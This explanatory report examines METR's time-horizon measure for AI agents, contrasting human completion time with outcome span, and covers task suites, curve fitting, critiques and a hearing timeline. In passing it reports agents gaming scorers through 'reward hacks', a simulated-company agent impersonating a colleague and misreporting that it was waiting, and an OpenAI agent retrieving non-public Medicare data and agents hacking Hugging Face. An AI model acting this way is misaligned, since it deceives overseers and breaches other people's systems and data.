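# Human completion time and consequence horizon in AI agent time-horizon metrics

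## Two durations attached to every task

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates what AI systems can do. It publishes a chart of the progress of AI agents since 2019. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), called it the most famous chart in AI. An agent here is a language model inside a program that lets it run commands, read the results and carry on over many steps. The chart plots each agent's *time horizon*, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR gives the same tasks to skilled people and to agents, and times the people. An agent's time horizon is the estimated length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time.

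Every task has at least two durations: the time the work takes, and the time that passes before anyone can tell whether it turned out well. METR's time horizon, shown in minutes and hours on the chart's vertical axis, refers to the first, though readers can easily misread it. In much of programming the two durations are nearly the same, because code can be tested within minutes of being written. For a pricing decision, a hire or the choice of a research topic, the second can be thousands of times as long as the first.

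### What a time horizon of eight hours means

METR tests AI agents on self-contained tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with precise instructions and a success test that a computer can apply. If METR reports a time horizon of eight hours for an agent, a curve fitted to the agent's past results predicts success in about half of its attempts at tasks of this kind that would take a competent professional, new to the project, about eight hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* allows for other success rates, and METR also publishes an 80% version, but "time horizon" with no percentage means the 50% one.

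An overall success rate of one half can combine very different results on individual tasks. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore partly reflects luck from one attempt to the next and partly reflects which tasks the agent can do at all.

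An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do a day of an employee's work. METR compares agents with a new hire or a freelance contractor, who lacks an established employee's background. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that can't be scored automatically.

### Four durations, two tasks

Two example tasks help distinguish the durations. In the first, from METR, the agent receives a Python tool that backtests trades by replaying them against past market data. It has to make the tool run about thirty times faster by writing custom code for graphics processors, without breaking anything. Kwa and colleagues list this as an eight-hour task. In the second, which is invented, someone at a company sets the price of a new product. They already have the cost figures and competitors' prices, and the decision takes half an hour. The company will judge the decision by the profit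 over the following six months.

| Duration | Speeding up a program | Setting a price |
|---|---|---|
| Human completion time | 8 hours | 30 minutes |
| Run time | probably a few hours at most | probably minutes |
| Outcome span | barely longer than the work | 6 months |
| Effect duration | as long as anyone uses the tool | possibly years |

**Human completion time** is the working time a skilled human needs to finish a task. METR uses it to measure task length, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses the same term. The pricing task has a human completion time of half an hour, which doesn't include the six months of sales after the work was done.

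Completion time depends a good deal on who does the task. METR hires professionals who have about five years' experience on average and don't know the project, and asks them to work fast. When Kwa and colleagues timed some real repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer roughly half an hour to an hour and a half.

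The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could work on them in parallel. Its example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

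**Run time** is the clock time the agent takes. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code quickly and partly because they take fewer actions, since they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. METR does not publish exact run times, which vary with the company that hosts the model and the software around it.

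OpenAI's account of its own research, *Research acceleration* (2026), also separates human completion time from run time. It sorts tasks by the estimated hours of human work they would require, and reports that agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI measures the agents' own work in "agent workdays" of eight hours' continuous running. According to a Russian-language article on the technology site ixbt.com, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the daily total per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 agent workdays. The later figure equals more than 45 hours of running a day, which is possible only because researchers run several agents at once. It does not show how long any one task would have taken a person.

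**Outcome span** is the calendar time from the start of the work to when someone judges its outcome. It can't be shorter than the work, and it has no upper limit. For the backtesting tool, it ends when the speed test and the checks on its functions have run, and for the price, it ends with the six-month review.

That date is partly a choice. The company could look at the first week's orders instead, or wait a year, and the same price might pass one review and fail the other. A task has a definite outcome span only once someone has decided what counts as its outcome and when to check it. In ordinary workplaces, nobody may have decided this, and Lee points out that people may disagree about whether work was done well even after it is complete.

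**Effect duration** is how long the effects of an action last, whether or not anyone judges them. The faster backtesting tool may stay in use for years, and any subtle error in the new code that the checks missed will mislead traders for just as long. A low opening price may shape what customers are willing to pay long after the review. Nearly everything an agent does has effects that outlast the judgment of it, so a long effect duration doesn't indicate a long outcome span. It doesn't indicate skill at steering events either, since a careless edit to a widely used program can have consequences for a decade.

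### A property of the task and a property of the agent

Human completion time and outcome span are properties of tasks. An agent's time horizon is the human completion time at which its predicted success falls to one half. Similarly, its *consequence horizon* is the longest outcome span at which it succeeds half the time, for work of a given human completion time. "Consequence horizon" is not an established term, but this report uses it to distinguish this quantity from METR's time horizon.

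Let *p*(*t*, *s*) be the probability that an agent succeeds at a task with human completion time *t* and outcome span *s*.

- The time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* falls to one half when the judgement comes as soon as the work ends.
- The consequence horizon for work of length *t* is the largest *s* at which *p*(*t*, *s*) is still at least one half.

To find an agent's consequence horizon, an evaluator would keep the amount of work fixed and vary the date of judgement. In a hypothetical example, an agent makes half-hour business decisions, such as setting prices. It succeeds at 80% of those that the company judges after a week, 65% after a month, 50% after four months and 30% after a year. Its consequence horizon for half-hour decisions is then four months. The horizon for decisions that need a full day of analysis might be longer or shorter, and an evaluator would have to measure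 it separately. An agent therefore has one consequence horizon for each amount of work.

The definition doesn't specify what counts as success, whereas METR's program task sets a clear target of a thirtyfold speed-up with every function intact. For the pricing decision, the company might require a fixed profit, which even a poor decision could meet in a booming market. Or it might require at least as much profit as an experienced manager's price would have earned, which means estimating sales at a price the company never charged. These two standards could give quite different consequence horizons for the same agent, so a figure in months means little until the standard is known.

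### Why the word "horizon" misleads

METR first addresses the misreading that the time horizon is how long an agent can work on its own. Kwa and colleagues describe their chart as showing the length of tasks that "autonomous" agents can complete, and explain in parentheses that length refers to the time human professionals take. A reader who skips the parentheses can easily make this mistake.

According to METR's list of frequently asked questions, the time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not the time the agent spends working on it. Thomas Kwa, a lead author on the paper, opened a list of clarifications that METR published in January 2026 with the same point. He describes the time horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. Serial labour is work whose steps must be done in order, as in the debugging example.

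Mistaking an agent's time horizon for its running time can lead readers to overestimate or underestimate how long it runs. An agent with an eight-hour time horizon may finish a task that takes a human eight hours in much less time. Another agent may run unattended for a week on a thousand small, separate problems and have a time horizon of one hour.

"Horizon" can also cause a subtler confusion, because in planning it means how far ahead one looks. A firm with a five-year planning horizon tries to take account of the next five years, however many hours its managers spend on the plan. Research on reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward, has measures closer to this sense. Daniel Filan, the host of a podcast on AI safety research, described one from memory in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, crediting it to his former colleague Cassidy Laidlaw. The method starts with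 a player that moves at random. It finds the player's best move assuming that everything afterwards will be random, then the best move assuming that the player will follow that improved rule from then on, and so on. Filan recalled that the number of rounds needed to reach good play is a good predictor of how well deep reinforcement learning copes with an environment. That number reflects how much the value of a move depends on later moves.

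METR had a different reason for measuring length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR post that launched the measure, says that agents struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for any single one. David Rein, a co-author of the paper, similarly said on AXRP that human completion time is a rough stand-in for the number of actions a task requires, though he thought the idea was hard to pin down. Even among METR's own tasks, completion time only loosely tracks the number of actions. One of the hard tasks is to find two inputs that give the same output under a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm for fingerprinting data, and Rein said it depends more on expertise than on a long series of actions.

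The two senses of "horizon" overlap to some degree. In eight hours of debugging, a bad decision in the first hour can ruin the seventh, so an agent that finishes such a task has coped with some of the consequences of its own earlier choices. But those consequences all arrive while the agent is still working and can see them and change course. The person who set the price, by contrast, has long since moved on to other work when the sales figures come in.

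### The question

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best agents had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and estimates of the doubling time for recent years are shorter. METR updated the measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original collection, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

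As time horizons get longer, it becomes more tempting to read them as spans of the future. Kwa has asked what a three-year time horizon would mean. It might describe an agent that can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual guidance from a manager, or one that can do the whole project without guidance. METR has no tasks that involve repeated exchanges with a human, so in his view the question has no right answer. Neither reading establishes whether the agent could make a decision in half an hour that proves sound three years later.

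People who hand work to agents will want to know that, because much consequential work resembles the pricing task. MIT Technology Review, as summarized by Newsroom America, gave the example of choosing a new research direction, where success is slow to confirm. If the human completion time of tasks agents can manage doubles every few months, what does that imply about the outcome spans they can manage?

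## How the time horizon is computed and when tasks are scored

METR computes a single figure in hours from a collection of programming tasks by timing people, running agents, marking each run as a pass or a fail, and fitting a curve to the results. Calendar time could enter at several of these steps. For example, a task might include a week's wait for customers to respond, or METR might wait a month after the agent finished before scoring the run.

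### The tasks

The original 170 tasks come from three suites. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems, each designed to take an expert eight hours. The other 66 are "software atomic actions" (SWAA), single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. METR wrote these because the earliest models on its chart, GPT-2 and GPT-3, could do almost nothing in the other two suites. The current version, Time Horizon 1.1, added longer tasks and dropped some flawed ones, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*.

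An HCAST task consists of written instructions, some starting files and a scoring program. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. Everything that affects the score is in the files when the agent submits its work, so the scoring program can run immediately.

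One RE-Bench task somewhat resembles a decision with a distant outcome. The agent has to choose the size of a language model and the number of training steps for a given computing budget, and predict how well the model will perform. It can experiment only with training runs less than a fiftieth as large, so it must extrapolate, as must someone who sets the price of a new product. But unlike the outcome of a pricing decision, the result of a training run doesn't depend much on when it takes place, and competitors can't change it.

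### Timing the people

METR's contractors work in the same computing environment as the agents. METR records the contractors' screens to prevent cheating, and pays them bonuses for finishing and for beating other people's times. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For 21 tasks they had no usable human time, so they relied on researchers' estimates.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful completion times, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. If three people finish a task in two, four and eight hours, the product is 64 and the cube root is four hours. The ordinary average would be four hours and 40 minutes, because the slowest time raises it more. In METR's January clarifications (METR, 2026), Thomas Kwa estimated that ordinary averages would make the tasks about 25% longer. On RE-Bench, however, everyone gets eight hours to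 reach the best score they can, and METR counts each task as eight hours long.

Leaving out failed attempts probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are. If someone gives up after six hours, that suggests the task takes longer than six hours, but the attempt isn't counted. On the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. Kwa and colleagues excluded failures partly because many seemed to have little to do with difficulty. Some people got bored, and the payment scheme rewarded giving up early to move on to another task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included the failures and got time horizons 28 to 47% longer, though the doubling time barely changed.

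The human clock stops when the person submits work that passes. If METR built a task that included a week's wait, it would have to decide whether to count the week towards the task's length. Human completion time, understood as working time, would exclude it. The problem hardly arises in the existing suites. The closest case is a RE-Bench training run, where a person may have to wait for the computer and the wait uses up part of the eight hours.

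### Running and scoring the agents

METR connects the model to a program that carries out its commands and returns the results. It now runs each task six times independently, for about a thousand runs in all, with limits on time and on the amount of text the model may process. When the agent submits its work, the scoring program grades it.

Many tasks are scored only as success or failure. For the others, METR sets a cut-off that represents human performance. In HCAST, the cut-off is the target score that the human contractors also aimed for, and in RE-Bench it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. If the cut-off is 0.7 and six runs score 0.95, 0.8, 0.75, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the first four count as successes and the other two as failures, regardless of how far each score is from the cut-off.

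The results then take at least a week or two to come out. Some of that time goes to restarting runs after technical breakdowns and looking for "reward hacks", where an agent gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Reviewers can change a run's score days after the agent has finished, but the scoring point is still the submission, because they examine a record of what the agent did and nothing that has happened in the world since then affects their decision.

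Scoring tasks later would rarely change the results because, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, their environments typically stay the same unless the agent acts on them. For example, a script that converts data correctly today will convert the same data correctly in March. METR therefore loses very little information by scoring immediately, whereas a company that judged a new price immediately would miss nearly all the relevant information, because customers would not yet have responded to the price. METR has also had people review agents' code as a whole, which lowered success rates considerably, but this changed who judged the code and by what standard, not how long after completion it was judged.

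### Fitting the curve

METR now has a length for each task and a set of passes and fails for each agent. It fits this formula, known as a logistic curve:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success, *t* is the task's human completion time and *h* is the agent's time horizon. β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so the predicted chance of success is 50% whatever the value of β.

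A computer searches for the values of *h* and β that best fit the agent's results. In this fit, each task in a family of *n* similar tasks has a weight of 1/√*n*, so that an agent can't get a long time horizon just by being good at one sort of puzzle. For example, nine related crossword tasks count as much as three unrelated tasks.

With natural logarithms, the formula can also take the form *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β). Take an invented agent with a time horizon of eight hours and a β of 0.86:

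| Human completion time | (*t*/*h*)^β | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.17 | 86% |
| 1 hour 36 minutes | 0.25 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 0.55 | 64% |
| 8 hours | 1.00 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1.82 | 36% |
| 32 hours | 3.29 | 23% |

If the task that took the three people two, four and eight hours was the one the agent passed in four runs out of six, the agent's 67% success rate on a four-hour task would lie close to the curve.

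The agent's 80% horizon is an hour and 36 minutes. At 80%, success is four times as likely as failure, so (*t*/*h*)^β equals one quarter. Solving for *t* gives *h*/4^(1/β), which is *h*/5 for this agent. A flatter curve widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of real models were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between 1 and about 0.77.

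That gap is wider than it would be if every task were a chain of equally risky steps and a mistake at any step caused the whole task to fail. In that case, an agent that succeeds half the time on eight-hour tasks would succeed a quarter of the time on 16-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The gap is probably wider because tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent. GPT-5's results also suggest this, since it always passed some tasks near its time horizon and always failed others.

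The 80% horizon is computed from the same two fitted numbers as the 50% horizon, so it isn't an independent measurement. Kwa points out that an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent gets better at its hardest tasks, because the improvement flattens the whole curve. The formula would also give the invented agent a 99% horizon of a little over two minutes, but METR doesn't publish figures like that. Kwa thinks they would require about 300 very varied tasks in each range of lengths, with well under 1% of them faulty.

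The formula also assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Using results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs, Fithian relaxed that assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's formula uses only one property of a task, its human completion time, *t*, and leaves out its outcome span, *s*. METR measures *p*(*t*, *s*) only where *s* is about as short as the work allows. When a person does one of these tasks, the outcome span is roughly the time they spend on it, at most 30 hours in the original collection. For an agent, it is roughly the length of the run, which is usually several times shorter.

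Both durations are therefore short, and they increase together. An eight-hour task is usually scored later than an eight-minute one because the work takes longer. Adding *s* to the formula wouldn't measure how well agents cope with delay, because the suites contain no half-hour tasks that are scored six months later.

### What counts as one task

METR doesn't count a bundle of independent pieces as one long task, so the thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't qualify. The same rule excludes searching ten million words of text for a few facts. One person could need weeks to do this, but a hundred people could divide up the text and finish much sooner.

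The rule is meant to make length reflect how much later steps depend on earlier ones, and there is some evidence that agents have improved at handling this dependence. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. Twelve of GPT-4's failures came from repeating an action that didn't work, compared with two of o1's. In one example of this from a model similar to GPT-4, the agent misplaced a backslash in a program and failed to fix it despite many attempts. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early or submitting an answer without checking it, although o1 was failing at harder tasks than GPT-4 had.

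Agents have mostly become better at handling consequences that arrive within seconds, such as error messages. METR's tasks also aren't part of any larger project, so the agent doesn't usually inherit decisions a colleague made long before, and nobody has to maintain its code afterward.

### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues list five ways their tasks differ from real work. A program does all the scoring, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely limited, a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt, and the environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it. To find out how much such differences matter, two contractors and a researcher checked the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 "messiness" factors and gave each task one point for each factor it had.

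The average was 3.2 points out of 16, and no task had more than 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that "write a good research paper" would get between 9 and 15, depending on the details. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than predicted from the task's length. This estimate can't hold for much higher scores, because it would put the success rate on a research paper with 12 points about 70 percentage points below that on an average task of the same length. It may also be too high even for METR's existing tasks, because the researchers chose factors that they expected to give current models trouble.

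Six of the factors concern mistakes that are hard to undo, environments that change, or poor feedback:

| Factor | When a task has it |
|---|---|
| Irreversible mistakes | A fairly weak practitioner would have more than a 20% chance of making a mistake in the first half of the work that permanently lowers the best score they could reach |
| Not easily resettable | The agent can't easily get back to the starting state unless it planned for this |
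| Limited resource | Success depends on careful use of something that runs out, such as a fixed number of guesses |
| Dynamic environment | Things that matter to success change even if the agent does nothing |
| Difficult counterfactuals | It is hard to tell whether an effect came from the agent's actions or from something else |
| No provided verification | The task offers no way to check the answer or score along the way |

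A decision about the price of a new product could easily have most of these. The company may not be able to undo a bad launch, the market changes, and nobody can be sure how much of a fall in sales is due to the price. But none of the 16 factors is the delay before the decision is judged, so the same decision would have the same messiness score whether the company judged it after a week or a year.

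Feedback seems to matter a good deal. Two of the tasks that are hardest for their length require the agent to guess a hidden function when every probe carries a penalty. All the models Kwa and colleagues examined often had trouble telling whether their solutions were right when they didn't have anything like a set of tests to run.

It isn't always obvious which kinds of mess will hurt agents, though. METR took a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of documents and made it messier by giving the folders random numbers and the files meaningless names. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions had mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. The new instructions left the name out, so it searched more widely. A delay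 that makes a decision harder for people might likewise affect agents differently, so its effect on them has to be tested.

### Problems that a computer can check

Adam Scholl (2025), in *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, objects to relying on problems that can be scored automatically, which he calls "benchmarkable". To write a program that recognizes a correct solution, someone must already know exactly what a solution has to look like, and often what partial progress looks like. Scholl argues that such problems tend to be easier because their solutions are closer to what people already know, though he allows for exceptions, including some famous open problems in mathematics. AI companies can also train their models against the same sort of test. He therefore suspects that benchmarks measure the skills current models are most likely to have, and that their scores overstate what the models can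 do on other problems.

In the discussion below the post, one of the METR paper's authors pointed to the paper's checks on realism, including the messiness ratings, which provide a partial answer. Agents do worse on messier tasks, but on tasks that take people less than an hour, their success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both the messier and the cleaner tasks.

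Scholl accepted that he had misdescribed some of the checks but still thought them too narrow, since real problems often require new ideas. Another commenter added that METR doesn't have very messy tasks. This seems the more serious problem for the reply, because similar progress on tasks with two and six messiness points is good evidence about tasks with seven but weak evidence about tasks with 13. Kwa concedes part of Scholl's case in METR's clarifications, where he says that companies can train models on anything a computer can grade, so it is hard to design gradable tasks that don't overestimate performance on real work.

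Some critics go further. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, starts from METR's own list of differences and concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also thinks that mechanical scoring favours clear-cut tasks, and he compares the chart with figures from inside companies. He finds that, on OpenAI's own research work, the length of task agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest. Four months at one company is limited evidence, but it comes from real work, unlike METR's comparison of messier and cleaner tasks.

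Scholl's objection is about not knowing what success looks like, and a late outcome is a separate obstacle. A company can specify its six-month profit target to the dollar, and a computer could check the accounts in a second, but only after the six months are over. Choosing a research direction may involve both difficulties, since the researchers may not know in advance what a good result looks like and will have to wait years for one.

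METR has begun to include work that a program can't score. In its November 2026 update, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to assess, and the researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks add human judgement, but the researchers judged the evaluations by their designs rather than by how well they worked once people used them.

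### The 16-hour ceiling

To locate the point where an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the agent fails, and it has been running out of them. On 8 May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. The notice was still up in September.

The uncertainty was already large below that level. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added in December 2025, had an estimated time horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from one hour and 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, which followed in February, Lee reports an estimate of 12 hours and an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR gets these intervals by drawing random samples from its own tasks and refitting the curve to each one. When an agent fails only a few tasks,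 the result depends heavily on whether the sample includes them.

The 16-hour limit comes from the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, not from the agents. It doesn't necessarily apply to the update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November, which added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. Kwa had already passed on a warning about such estimates from his colleague Tom Cunningham, who said that most of the longer tasks in the older suite lacked measured human times. If METR's estimates for those tasks were consistently too high or too low, it could misjudge how much progress had sped up in 2025.

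Longer tasks are also harder to score automatically. Kwa and colleagues expect that realistic, difficult tasks will often need a human grader because their success criteria are too complicated for a program to check. A person can still grade a month-long project on the day it is submitted, so its outcome span would be about a month if a human did the work, and probably less if an agent did. Adding such projects would raise the ceiling on human completion time and lengthen outcome spans, but the suite would still lack decisions that take half an hour and prove right or wrong six months later.

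## How human completion time and outcome span come apart

Such decisions exist because very little ties the time a task takes a person to the date on which someone judges it. Since nobody can judge a result before the work is done, the outcome span is the run time, *r*, plus the delay between the end of the work and the judgement, *d*:

*s* = *r* + *d*

Human completion time, *t*, affects *s* only through *r*, because an agent usually needs longer for tasks that take people longer. If an agent works *k* times as fast as a person, *r* = *t*/*k*, so *s* = *t*/*k* + *d*.

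The delay before a result is judged can be any length, so even short work can have a long outcome span. The outcome span can also be shorter than the human completion time, because agents usually work faster than people. Suppose an agent works four times as fast as a person. It finishes an eight-hour task in two hours, and if a program scores the result at once, the outcome span is a quarter of the human completion time. If the same agent sets a price, which would take a person half an hour, and the company judges the price after six months, the outcome span is almost 9,000 times the human completion time.

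METR reports this speed advantage only for successful runs, and an agent that gets stuck can take longer than a person would. Some work also contains waits that the agent can't shorten, such as training a machine learning model on a fixed set of computers. A forced wait *w* adds a third term, so *s* = *t*/*k* + *w* + *d*, and a faster agent reduces only *t*/*k*. Making the pricing agent ten times faster would shorten its six-month span by less than seven minutes.

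### Four combinations

In the table below, a judgement counts as late if the delay after the work is longer than the work itself.

| | Judged soon | Judged late |
|---|---|---|
| **Short work** | Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation: 9 minutes, scored on submission | Checking an invoice: seconds to an hour or more, with a slow pace noticed after about 4 weeks |
| **Long work** | Making a backtesting tool thirty times faster with custom code for graphics processors: 8 hours, scored on submission | Writing a five-year plan: 5 months, with the results known after 5 years |

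Both tasks on the left are METR's, and the scoring can be immediate because nothing that happens afterwards would change the result.

The invoice example comes from a 1961 book by the psychologist Elliott Jaques. *Measurement of Responsibility* (Laner, Crossman and Baker, 1969), a study of his methods, retells it. The invented pricing decision would go in the same cell, but it is a clearer case because the company judges that decision by itself, whereas the clerk's manager judges each invoice only as part of several weeks' output.

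The five-year plan, an example from the management blogger Manasclerk (2004), could move to the left-hand column. The planner's boss could judge the plan as a document, as soon as the five months of writing are over, or by its results, years later. A reader who commented on the post argued that whoever is responsible for the results should also own the plan, in which case the five months of writing can't be the longest task in that person's job. The plan's place in the table therefore depends on what the organization holds the planner responsible for, as well as on the work.

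### Why some outcomes arrive late

The simplest reason the two differ is that some outcomes involve waiting. A factory has to order, install and run new equipment before anyone can tell whether it was worth the money, and the person who chose the equipment can do other work in the meantime.

Many outcomes also depend on how other people respond. After a price change, customers decide whether to buy and competitors decide whether to undercut the new price. Unlike the wait for a machine to be delivered, the wait for these responses may have no predictable end, and the responses can change which price would have been best.

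In other cases there is evidence from the first day, but too little to judge by. The manager in Jaques's example expects the clerk to check 30 to 35 invoices a day. If the clerk slips to 28 or 29, no single day looks wrong, since some invoices take seconds and others more than an hour. After two working weeks the clerk is 10 to 20 invoices behind, which the manager might just notice. The manager may need another week or two to be sure enough to say something.

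The delay arises because chance variation hides the shortfall at first. As a rough model, suppose the clerk's daily total normally varies with a standard deviation of three invoices, each day independently of the others, and the clerk starts checking 1.5 too few a day. After *n* days the shortfall is 1.5*n*, while the chance variation in the running total is about 3√*n*. The shortfall reaches twice the chance variation after 16 working days, or just over three weeks. If the clerk fell short by only 0.75 invoices a day, reaching that point would take 64 working days. Halving the error quadruples the time needed to detect it, so the outcome span of a task like this depends partly on how small a mistake the judge wants to catch.

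An irreversible decision isn't necessarily judged later than a reversible one, but the judgement covers less work. If the company can change its price every week, someone can spend half an hour each week reviewing the orders and adjusting the price. Over the six months, those 26 reviews add up to 13 hours of work, each building on the ones before, and the final profit reflects all of them. If the company has instead promised its customers a fixed price for the six months, the profit reflects a single half-hour decision that whoever made it had no chance to correct.

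### Ninety-eight actions, two changes

AI agent researchers often call a task "long" without meaning either human completion time or outcome span. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) use an example from a simulated software company to show how much the possible meanings differ. The agent had to use the company's chat system to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, then copy the code and start a server. Instead, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

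The run lasted 22 minutes and contained 98 actions, but only two of them changed anything outside the agent: the new account name and the message to the wrong person. Wang and colleagues consider these two changes the ones that matter. They list seven things that can make a run long:

- repetitions of the agent's basic loop of acting and reading the result
- calls to tools
- the amount of text the model processes
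- clock time
- changes to the outside world
- the number of agents taking part
- the number of separate sessions

None of these is outcome span. Clock time comes closest, but it stops when the run ends.

Wang and colleagues also distinguish the length a task requires from the length of an actual run. Repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty, so a long run may reflect those failures rather than a demanding task. Like METR, they treat human completion time as a measure of difficulty. They call a task "long-horizon" when its outcome depends substantially on remembering what has happened, tracking how its parts depend on one another, or recovering from problems over repeated interactions.

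*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents, defines a task's horizon more simply, as the number of decisions, actions or interactions it requires in sequence. The survey distinguishes this from how much text a model can consider at once and from whether a system keeps information between sessions, because researchers often confuse the three. By this definition, choosing a price once and leaving it alone has a very short horizon, even if the company waits five years to judge the decision.

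Mistakes can take a while to show even within a run. In 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the original error typically occurred about 18% of the way through, and the typical gap before the visible failure was 67% of the run, or about 15 minutes in a 22-minute run. Claude, Anthropic's model, did the classification and rated its own confidence as only medium for more than half of the records. In a real company, the renamed account could cause trouble for much longer than 15 minutes, because colleagues might write to the wrong person until somebody noticed.

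### Non-public files and a parliamentary hearing

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending retrieved non-public files from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The dates in the table come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on emails and text messages released to parliament. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the access to 18 June, the date in the United States at the time.

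| Date in Australia | Days since the access | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent retrieves the data, at around 4 or 5 a.m. |
| 12 August | 54 | By now OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 15 September | 88 | The agency confirms that its portal had a weakness |
| 6 October | 109 | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologizes at a parliamentary hearing |
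| 23 November | 157 | The government releases the emails and messages |

Nobody has published a human completion time for what the agent did, so the ratio between completion time and outcome span can't be calculated for this case. But the act was brief, and people were still judging it months later. Anyone scoring the agent's answer about medical spending could have done so the same morning, and the same run would then have had an outcome span of a few hours at most.

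The 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident depended on when somebody looked, not on how long its effects took to appear. The company found the incident by reviewing old runs after it emerged that its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, another technology firm. That could easily have happened much later. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the access might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't emailed the agency, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

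By October, people were judging OpenAI's conduct as well as the agent's. OpenAI had said that it found no evidence of access to patients' records, and much of the criticism concerned its delay in telling the government. Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had learned that it was better to share partial information. The 109 days are the outcome span of the agent's act, but the apology also covered decisions that people at OpenAI had made since. The government was still considering whether the access had broken Australian law, so the hearing wasn't the final judgement.

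### Jaques's time-span of discretion

Jaques measured people's work by calendar time in the 1950s, when he was a consultant to Glacier Metals, a British maker of metal parts with recurring pay disputes. He wanted to compare jobs as different as a foreman's and a vice-president's. According to Saffo (2011) in *Time Span of Discretion*, Jaques noticed that line workers there concentrated on tasks they could finish in a shift, managers on tasks of six months or more, and the chief executive on goals several years away.

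Laner and colleagues tested Jaques's method in factories around San Francisco Bay. As they explain it, Jaques divided each job into a prescribed part, where a supervisor can check whether the worker followed the rules, and a discretionary part, which relies on the worker's own judgement. He couldn't measure discretion directly, so he measured how long a worker could use slightly poor judgement before their manager would find out.

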